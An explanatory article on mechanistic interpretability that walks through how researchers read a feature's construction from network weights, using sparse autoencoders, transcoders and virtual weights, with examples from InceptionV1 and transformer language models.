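# Reading how a neural network builds a feature from its weights

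## Features, weights and what it means to read how a feature is built

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One of its techniques starts from something the network can detect, such as a car in a photograph, and works backwards through the weights to find the simpler things the network combines to detect it. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the result should hold for every input, not just the examples a researcher tried.

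### The parts of a network

A neural network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. In many networks the non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activity in one neuron excites a later neuron if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

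Image networks rely mostly on convolutions. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of weights across the image, so the connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is a grid (five by five, say) with one weight for each relative position. This makes the connection easy to look at. If the weights are positive along the top and negative along the bottom, the later neuron responds when the earlier neuron's pattern lies above the centre.

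Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Two kinds of sublayer update these vectors. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, with strengths that depend on the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each token separately. It maps the vector to a large set of neurons, applies the non-linear function and maps the result back. Each sublayer adds its output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This means the output of a component in layer 2 can affect layer 10 directly,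 without passing through the neurons in between.

### Features and superposition

The activations of a layer on one input form a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in that space. Sometimes the direction lies along one axis, so a single neuron represents the feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neuron detects cars and is in mixed4c, a layer rather late in the network.

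Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite this neuron and found a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish them.

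The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, unless both are present at once, in which case $h = 0$ and both seem to be absent. Such errors are uncommon when the features are rare. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, the scheme fails on one input in ten thousand.

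Superposition concerns the angles between features, while polysemanticity depends on the choice of axes, though people often treat the two as the same. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, make both neurons polysemantic even though the feature directions don't overlap.

### Finding features that are not neurons

If the features don't line up with the neurons, researchers have to estimate the directions from data. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, it approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

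$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of dictionary feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ measures how active that feature is on input $\mathbf{x}$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and focused on the one with 4,096.

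Each dictionary feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the current activations switch the feature on. The SAE takes the dot product of this vector and the activations, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The decoder vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The two vectors can differ because the encoder has to detect the feature among similar ones, while the decoder has to represent it. Some autoencoders force them to be identical, but Bricken and colleagues let them differ and found this useful. Three of their features responded to different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) and had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors tilted away from one another, which helps to keep one feature from switching on in place of another. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda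 reported that the median cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.5 in his replication, where 1 would mean the same direction.

A transcoder has almost the same design as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, it takes the *input* of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's *output*. It also does this through a large set of features, few of which are active at a time. Its encoder vectors belong to the space that the MLP reads from and its decoder vectors to the space that the MLP writes to, so each feature stands for a step of the computation in which a pattern in the input causes a particular vector to be added to the output. Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without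 knowing which was which, and could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's.

The items in such a dictionary are estimates and may not be the network's own features. An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the layer contains sparse, linear features, so Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latents". They also cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Reading the weights is partly a way to find out, because a dictionary item is harder to dismiss as an artefact when we can understand how the network builds it.

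### Three questions about one feature

"How does the network represent cars?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different weights.

Asking how a feature is built can mean asking which neurons represent it. In mixed4c, a single neuron represents the car feature. In the next layer, InceptionV1 has no pure car detector and spreads the feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. For an SAE trained on neuron activations, the decoder vector shows which neurons represent a feature, since it holds one coefficient for each neuron. But a list of the neurons that carry "car" only locates the feature in the layer. It doesn't explain why those neurons became active, for example because earlier neurons detected wheels.

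It can also mean asking which earlier features cause this one. This is construction in the strict sense, and it is what "reading how a feature is built" refers to. The relevant weights are those that lead into the car neuron. Window detectors excite the neuron from the upper part of its convolutional grid, and wheel detectors excite it from the lower part. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a car neuron by generating an image to match all the incoming weights at each grid position. The result is a grid of small pictures with windows above wheels.

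It can also mean asking what the feature affects later. To answer that, we look at the weights that lead out of the car neuron to downstream layers and eventually to the network's final output for the photograph. Upstream means in an earlier layer, and downstream means in a later one. For a transcoder feature, the decoder vector helps answer this question because it is what the feature adds to the layer's output.

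The three answers should fit together, and researchers use each to check the others. Olah and colleagues treat how a feature is built and how it is used as separate arguments for their interpretation of a neuron. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point about SAEs. SAE training doesn't use a feature's downstream effects, so sensible effects are evidence that the feature has a role in the network and isn't merely a pattern in the data. But the questions are still distinct, since a neuron that pushes the network towards the answer "car" might be responding to wheels or to tarmac.

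### Weights, activations and attributions

We can also investigate what makes the car neuron fire by running the network on a photograph and computing activations and attributions. An activation is how strongly a neuron or feature responds to that input. An attribution is how much one unit contributed to another on that input. In the simplest case, it is the earlier unit's activation multiplied by the weight between the two units.

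Suppose the weight from a window detector to the car neuron is 0.5 and the weight from a wheel detector is 0.6. In a photograph of a car parked behind a low wall that hides its wheels, the window detector has an activation of 4 and the wheel detector has an activation of 0. The attributions are therefore 2 for windows and 0 for wheels. Both are correct for this photograph, but a researcher who had only this photograph would conclude that wheels don't affect the car neuron. The weight of 0.6 shows that they do when the wheel detector is active.

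Dunefsky and colleagues use this problem to argue for transcoders. An attribution on one input doesn't show whether other upstream features would have had the same effect, or whether the same upstream feature sometimes has no effect. Averaging over many inputs gives a better general picture but hides how important a connection is on any single input. With transcoders, the attribution between two features splits into the upstream feature's activation, which changes with the input, and a fixed weight determined by the upstream feature's decoder vector and the downstream feature's encoder vector.

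Weights cover every connection the network could use, including some that it never uses on real data and others that exist only because features share a small space (interference weights). In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that tracing attributions explains why a model did what it did on a specific example, but explaining the model in general requires understanding its weights. They suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to this.

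### Where the practice comes from

Researchers have long made pictures of the *first* layer of weights in image networks, which connects directly to pixel colours, but they paid very little attention to the weights between hidden layers. Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and in 2020 and 2021 a group centred on OpenAI published a series of articles on InceptionV1 in the online journal *Distill*. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody had mapped hidden-layer weights to meaningful algorithms before this project. The approach worked remarkably well for neurons with one meaning but stalled at polysemantic ones. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" such neurons into pure features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, independently, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used SAEs to do roughly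 that for language models. Connections between SAE features were still hard to read through an MLP layer, because its thousands of non-linear neurons make the connection change from input to input. Transcoders removed that difficulty for paths through MLPs in 2024, and *DifFRACT* (2026) has since adapted them to a model that generates images. The goal has changed little since InceptionV1. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes it as reading a network like a computer program, with an account of each part that holds in every context.

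### The procedure in order

In practice researchers move back and forth between the steps, but the logical order is this:

1. Choose a feature and establish where the network represents it. For an SAE feature, this means reading the decoder vector.
2. Calculate the connections to the feature from features in earlier layers, by multiplying the weights along the path between them.
3. Select the strongest connections and label the upstream features at their far end. A long tail of small weights goes unread at this point, and Voss and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the story it hides.
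4. Compare the pattern with known circuit motifs, the arrangements of connections that recur in many circuits.
5. Look for large weights that have no useful effect, and for causes that the weights leave out, such as the strength of attention between two tokens.
6. Test the reading. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights: with the wheel connections set to zero, the car neuron should respond less to a car in full view and just as before to the one behind the wall.

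## Reading the decoder vector: which neurons represent the feature

For an SAE trained on neuron activations, each entry of a feature's decoder vector is the amount the feature adds to one neuron's reconstructed activation per unit of the feature's activation. To read the vector, researchers sort the entries by absolute size and look up the neurons with the largest ones.

### Size, sign and concentration

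Take a layer with four neurons and a feature whose decoder vector is (1.8, 0.6, −0.6, 0.2). When the feature has an activation of 2, it adds 3.6 to the reconstruction of the first neuron and subtracts 1.2 from that of the third. The minus sign is worth keeping because the negative entry corrects for other terms in the sum. Without it, the constant vector or another active feature would make the third neuron's reconstruction too high. The sign doesn't mean that the neuron's own activation is negative, which is impossible for a neuron that ends in a ReLU.

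The length of the vector means little on its own, because doubling every entry and halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs fix every decoder vector at length 1, while others let the length vary and scale the feature's activation by it. It is safest to divide each vector by its length before comparing entries between features. Here the length is 2, so the result is (0.9, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1).

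The squares of these entries add up to 1, so we can treat each square as that neuron's share of the vector: 81% for the first neuron, 9% each for the second and third, and 1% for the fourth. This vector is concentrated on one neuron, while (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) gives each neuron 25% and is as spread out as a four-neuron vector can be. In a length-1 vector, the entry with the largest absolute value is also the vector's cosine similarity with that neuron's axis, so its size is a convenient single measure of concentration.

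If one neuron dominates the decoder vector, what researchers already know about that neuron is a good first guess about the feature, although the feature may be active on only some of the inputs that activate the neuron. If the vector is spread across many neurons, no single neuron is an adequate label for the feature. The top neurons may all be polysemantic, and the feature may be the one meaning they share. However, a vector can be spread out without superposition, as in the earlier example of two rotated features.

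This entry-by-entry reading doesn't work for transcoders or for SAEs trained on the residual stream, because the entries of their decoder vectors are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. Researchers instead compare the whole vector with something else in the same space, such as the vectors that MLP neurons write or the model's output vocabulary.

### Why the encoder vector is different

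Suppose two features share two neurons. Feature A has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8), so the vectors overlap. If A's encoder vector were also (1, 0), an input containing only B would give A a score of 0.6, and A would switch on by mistake. The encoder vector (1, −0.75) avoids this because it gives A a score of 1 when only A is present and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 when only B is.

The cosine similarity between A's two vectors is now 0.8. The second neuron doesn't represent A at all, but it has a large weight in A's encoder vector because the encoder uses it as evidence that B is present. The decoder vector therefore shows which neurons represent a feature and what the feature contributes later. Tracing the feature back to earlier layers starts from the encoder vector.

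In real dictionaries, the gap is often large. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured it for SAEs on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight language models from Google and Meta. The average cosine similarity between a feature's two vectors was about 0.8 in Gemma, dipping to about 0.55 in the early layers, and substantially lower throughout Llama.

### Features and neurons in InceptionV1

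InceptionV1 is a good network for trying this because the *Distill* group had already labelled many of its neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) was an early application of SAEs to the network. Gorton trained them on five early layers, with two to eight dictionary features per neuron, and did not constrain the length of the decoder vectors. The names in the paper give the layer, then "f" for a feature or "n" for a neuron, then a number.

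The feature mixed3b/f/95 is a fairly general boundary detector. Its largest decoder entry is for neuron 376, which also responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side. The SAE seems to split this neuron into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Giving the feature the neuron's label would have been nearly right, but would have included a preference for fur that belongs to the fur-specific feature.

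In an earlier layer, the feature conv2d1/f/196 detects a brightness gradient. Its top neuron is conv2d1/n/44, which the *Distill* group had been unable to categorise. That neuron contributes to features for brightness gradients in various orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor filters (striped patterns). Looking it up doesn't help explain the feature, because the feature is much easier to understand than the neuron.

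Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The three features with the largest weights on it were a detector for each of the two curves and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits the suspicion, because a single curve that activates both its own detector and the double-curve one adds more to the loss when the penalty is higher. The result also means that the list of features for a neuron depends partly on a training setting.

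Some features had no neuron of their own. The curve detector neurons in mixed3b cover many orientations but leave gaps. Gorton tested neurons and features on artificial curves of different orientations and radii, and found that some features closely matched known neurons while others responded to curves in the gaps. Gorton chose all of these examples and expects them to be typical, but doesn't try to show this systematically.

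### Features spread across branches

We can also measure concentration over groups of neurons. From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 runs convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs. To save computation, Gorton first trained the mixed3b SAE only on the branch with 5×5 grids, assuming that a feature would stay in the branch whose grid size suited it best.

A later SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed that this was often wrong. The share of a feature on the 5×5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%, and the features most concentrated on that branch tended to be curve detectors. Gorton thinks the original features are still valid, but an SAE that covers one branch can't find features hidden by superposition across branches, and its decoder vectors omit any neurons in other branches.

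These shares leave out negative entries, which can change the result. If the first two neurons in the four-neuron example were on one branch, that branch would have about 99% of the squared length without the negative entry and 90% with it.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued this work in the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE covered a whole layer and kept exactly 32 features active at a time. Bozoukov also tied the encoder and decoder weights, which reduces the number of features that never activate, but the encoder then can't tilt away from overlapping features as it did in the example of A and B.

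Features on the 5×5 branches of mixed4b to mixed4e mostly concerned animals, with animals facing left or right in the earlier layers and particular species in the later ones. In mixed4d, colour features had a large share of their weight on a 1×1 branch, and features for animal parts had between 0.4 and 0.6 of theirs on the 5×5 branch. A mixed4c feature for animals near the bottom of the image had about 40% of its norm on the 5×5 branch. Bozoukov calls this feature specialised, which here means something much weaker than confined to one branch. Whether 40% is high depends on how many of the layer's neurons are on the branch, since a feature spread evenly over the layer would still have some share on every branch. Bozoukov doesn't compare the shares with that baseline and presents examples rather than a full catalogue, so the pattern is only suggestive.

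### How many transcoder features are really neurons?

Researchers built transcoders for language models because they thought MLP neurons were too polysemantic to read. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and reported that many of the transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

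A transcoder's decoder vector has no entry for each neuron, but every MLP neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, so we can compare the two directly. The input side takes more work. The models in the study have gated MLPs, in which a neuron with gate weights $\mathbf{w}_g$ and "up" weights $\mathbf{w}_u$ has the activation

$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_g \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_u \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

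where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When the gate's input is large and positive, $\sigma$ leaves it almost unchanged, and the neuron is roughly the product of two dot products. If the two are similar in size, the input direction that changes the activation fastest is $\mathbf{w}_u + \mathbf{w}_g$ when the activation is positive and $\mathbf{w}_u - \mathbf{w}_g$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with opposite output vectors.

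Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarities above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7) with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster. Gemma 3 rescales each coordinate of the MLP's output, and its transcoders learn to predict the rescaled version. For some of the tests, the researchers therefore divide the decoder vectors by the scaling factors entry by entry, since dividing by the overall length wouldn't undo the rescaling.

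Requiring both vectors to match is important because a feature can write almost the same vector as a neuron and still be active on quite different inputs. One test measured how well a neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active, using pairs with a decoder similarity of at least 0.8. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.22 for pairs with encoder similarities between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.96 for those between 0.7 and 0.85.

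The share of neuron features depends heavily on how one counts. With the 0.6 threshold, neuron features two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Their share of feature activations was much higher, at 57.9% and 82.8%, because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. With the stricter 0.7 threshold, their share of active features, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The shares were usually lower in the early layers.

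A neuron feature also differs from its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. On a test of interpretability, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it included weaker ones. The dictionary can therefore still be useful when one neuron dominates a decoder vector, because the feature may pick out the more interpretable part of what the neuron does.

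### The features that do not match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski are sceptical about the remaining features. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian (the matrix of how much every output changes with every input) with that of the original MLP. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the remaining features. Finally, in one type of transcoder, the encoder vectors of the remaining features stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. So an encoder vector can contain leftovers from initialisation as well as corrections for overlap.

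The abstract goes further and claims that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. The appendix doesn't fully support this. In transcoders with a different activation function, JumpReLU, about 67,000 features recurred between runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore had no matching neuron, which the paper doesn't explain. Training choices also affect the count. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors to neuron directions, 92% of features ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5, compared with 11% from a random start.

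Some of the unmatched features also appear to be useful. Across 1,500 common two-word phrases, the strongest example for the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase contained it 75.6% of the time, while the strongest example for the best neuron almost never did. A case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. Of 87 features that write to the part of the residual stream used for addition, 63 closely match neurons that earlier research had identified. Removing only those 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artefacts of training, but removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, which is hard to explain if the 24 do nothing.

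Other decoder vectors look like short sums of neurons. On a prompt that asks Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", a feature called F28197 is active in layer 22, and its strongest examples all contain the token "red". Its decoder vector is approximately

$$0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

where each $n$ is the vector that a neuron writes. Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent". Neuron 7405 responds to colour words in general. The other two respond to fragments such as "rid" and "rig", and to the letter R. A plausible reading is that the colour neuron settles which meaning of neuron 5039 applies. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the decoder vector, up from 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone, which leaves about 28% of the squared length unexplained. The study calls this weak evidence. It also can't say whether the model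 itself uses such combinations or the transcoder merely finds them convenient, or what the more diffuse decoder vectors correspond to.

### Projecting the decoder vector onto the vocabulary

For a decoder vector in the residual stream, the output vocabulary is often easier to read than the neurons. A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the final residual-stream vector and multiplying it by a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for each token. We can do the same to a single decoder vector:

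$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = \text{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)\, W_U$$

The result has one entry per token, and the largest entries belong to the tokens that the feature promotes directly. For feature 0 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The projection leaves out what later layers do with the feature. It also normalises the decoder vector by itself, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream, so the scores are better for ranking tokens than for predicting exact logits.

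Liu and Deng used this projection to estimate how many SAE features have a coherent set of output tokens. They kept three of 23 possible measures: whether the top ten tokens have similar spellings, whether the model's own embeddings of those tokens are close together, and whether the scores concentrate on a few of the top 100 tokens. A feature had to pass all three to count as "semantic". The cut-off for each measure was its median in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

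On average, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. The rate was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from almost zero to over 50% in the final layer. The percentages mean little because they depend on the cut-offs. Moving the cut-offs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the Gemma-2-9B average from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers barely changed, so it is the more reliable result.

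As a check, Liu and Deng asked another language model whether each feature's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification (Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the sample contained only features that had passed all three measures or failed all three. A feature that promotes the names of planets could easily fail on spelling and pass on the embeddings, so the check would have left it out.

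They also set the activations of 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers to zero, each on a text that strongly activated the feature. This subtracts the activation times the decoder vector from the residual stream. They did the same to a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the other feature changed the same logit by 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison is a little unfair, since the measured token is the one that the semantic feature points towards. The change in the whole predicted distribution is better evidence. Its median size, measured as KL divergence, was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most 0.005 for the others.

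Some features affect attention more than they affect output tokens. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, so Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices and simulated the attention between every pair of features. They called a feature a query specialist if more than 95% of its simulated attention in at least one head went to ten features. By this test, 53.8% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama were query specialists. Key hubs, which attract an average of over 25% of the attention from their ten strongest queries, were much rarer. The simulation divides attention among all the features in the dictionary, although only a small part of the dictionary is active on any real text.

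Interventions also supported these predictions. In every layer tested, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than removing a matched feature did in at least 93% of pairs. For key hubs, the figure was at least 88%. The hubs' effects were small in absolute terms, typically about 0.001 of the attention from each later token, averaged over many tokens.

All of this describes how the model uses a feature, but explains very little about how the model builds one. The formula for $\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$ contains neither the encoder vector nor any weights from earlier layers, so two features with the same decoder vector but different causes would get the same list of tokens. Setting a feature's activation to zero also removes what the feature writes without testing what switches it on, as Liu and Deng themselves point out.

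They come closest to showing how a feature is built when they project its *encoder* vector onto the model's input embeddings, which predicts which input tokens directly activate the feature. In Llama, this gives coherent lists of tokens for many features in the first few layers, but for hardly any after the first third of the model. By then, the residual stream also contains the outputs of many earlier layers. To find out which of those outputs a feature responds to, we have to compare its encoder vector with the decoder vectors of upstream features.

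## Calculating the connections from earlier layers

An upstream feature adds its decoder vector to some set of activations, the weights on the path map that vector to a later layer, and the downstream feature takes the dot product of the resulting vector with its encoder vector. This dot product is the virtual weight, which is how much the downstream feature's pre-activation (its total input before any threshold or ReLU) rises when the upstream feature's activation rises by 1. The cases below differ mainly in the path.

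### From neurons to directions

We don't need to calculate the connection between two neurons in adjacent layers, because the network already stores the weight. A convolutional layer stores its weights as a four-dimensional array, with two dimensions for relative position, one for the upstream neuron and one for the downstream neuron. Fixing the two neurons leaves the grid described earlier.

Now suppose that the features are directions and that a weight matrix $W$ connects the two layers, with $W_{ba}$ the weight from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$. Upstream feature $i$ contributes its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the first layer. The matrix turns this into $W\mathbf{d}_i$, and downstream feature $j$ reads it with its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_j$:

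$$V_{ij} = \mathbf{e}_j \cdot W\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_b \sum_a e_{j,b}\, W_{ba}\, d_{i,a}$$

Each pair of neurons contributes one term. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every term but one is zero, leaving the weight between two neurons.

This calculation can separate the effects of features that share polysemantic neurons. Suppose a downstream neuron has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 from two upstream neurons, which together represent two features with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The virtual weight from the first feature is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and from the second it is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Both upstream neurons help represent the first feature, and both have large weights, but their contributions cancel, so that feature has no effect on the downstream neuron.

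The formula is exact only if everything between the two features is linear. If the downstream SAE reads activations after a ReLU, the formula is only approximate because the ReLU lies between the features.

### Features that meet in the residual stream

In a transformer, features in different layers can meet directly in the residual stream. Addition leaves the upstream feature's vector unchanged, so $W$ drops out:

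$$V_{ij} = \mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

The same formula works for other things that write to the residual stream. Replacing $\mathbf{d}_i$ with the token embeddings projects the encoder vector onto them, and Dunefsky and colleagues call the result the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were mostly Polish surname endings, such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". For an MLP neuron, the neuron's output vector replaces $\mathbf{d}_i$. In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, a transcoder feature and the neuron it closely matched had similar connections to the rest of the circuit.

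Calculating these products in bulk takes little compute. *Circuit Insights* (2025), for instance, multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the whole decoder matrix of every earlier layer. But there can be a great many products. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits, which turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. All of these weights are products of much smaller matrices that share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so the larger number doesn't mean that the model contains more information.

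### Why MLP neurons block the calculation

Suppose we have an SAE feature before an MLP and another one after it. The path between them goes through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. On a single input we can still measure the connection by multiplying the earlier feature's activation $f_i$ by a gradient, which is the rate at which the later feature's activation $f_j$ changes as $f_i$ changes:

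$$f_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i} = f_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \mathbf{y}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial f_i}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ stands for the MLP's activations. The trouble is that $\partial \mathbf{y}/\partial f_i$ depends on the input. For example, a ReLU neuron might receive the upstream feature with a weight of 1. If its other inputs add up to 2, a small rise in the upstream feature raises the neuron's output by the same amount. If they add up to −5, the neuron stays at zero and the same rise has no effect. So the connection is 1 in one text and 0 in another, and with thousands of neurons it can have a different value for almost every text.

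Transcoders get round this by replacing the MLP with a sum of features that each have one encoder vector, one non-linearity and one decoder vector. The derivation is short. The pre-activation of feature $j$ in a later transcoder is

$$h_j = \mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream and $b_j$ is a constant. Since $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, an earlier MLP contributes $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}')$, where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the residual stream that the earlier MLP reads. If that MLP's transcoder is accurate, its output is approximately $\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{d}_i$ plus a constant vector. Substituting this in gives the contribution of each upstream feature:

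$$\text{attribution}_{i \to j} = \underbrace{f_i(\mathbf{x}')}_{\text{depends on the input}} \;\times\; \underbrace{(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)}_{\text{same for every input}}$$

The non-linearity is now inside $f_i$, so we can follow a longer path in steps that each end at a feature we can try to interpret. If feature $k$ affects $i$, $i$ affects $j$, and $i$ is active, the contribution along that path is $f_k\,(\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{e}_i)(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$. To continue backwards, Dunefsky and colleagues replace the target's encoder vector with $(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)\,\mathbf{e}_i$ and repeat the calculation.

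Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The virtual weight from feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ adds up the decoder vectors that $t$ has had a chance to read:

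$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{d}_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{e}_t$$

For a feature in layer 3 and a target in layer 6, this means the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5.

These calculations rely on the transcoder reproducing the MLP's output accurately. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. The virtual weights don't account for anything that the unreconstructed part of the output contributes to a downstream feature.

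### A worked example

In this example, a target feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, −0.5), and three upstream features write to the same three-dimensional residual stream. The virtual weight from feature A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the other two are calculated the same way. The last two columns give the activations on one token and the resulting attributions.

| Upstream feature | Decoder vector | Virtual weight | Activation | Attribution |
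|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| C | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

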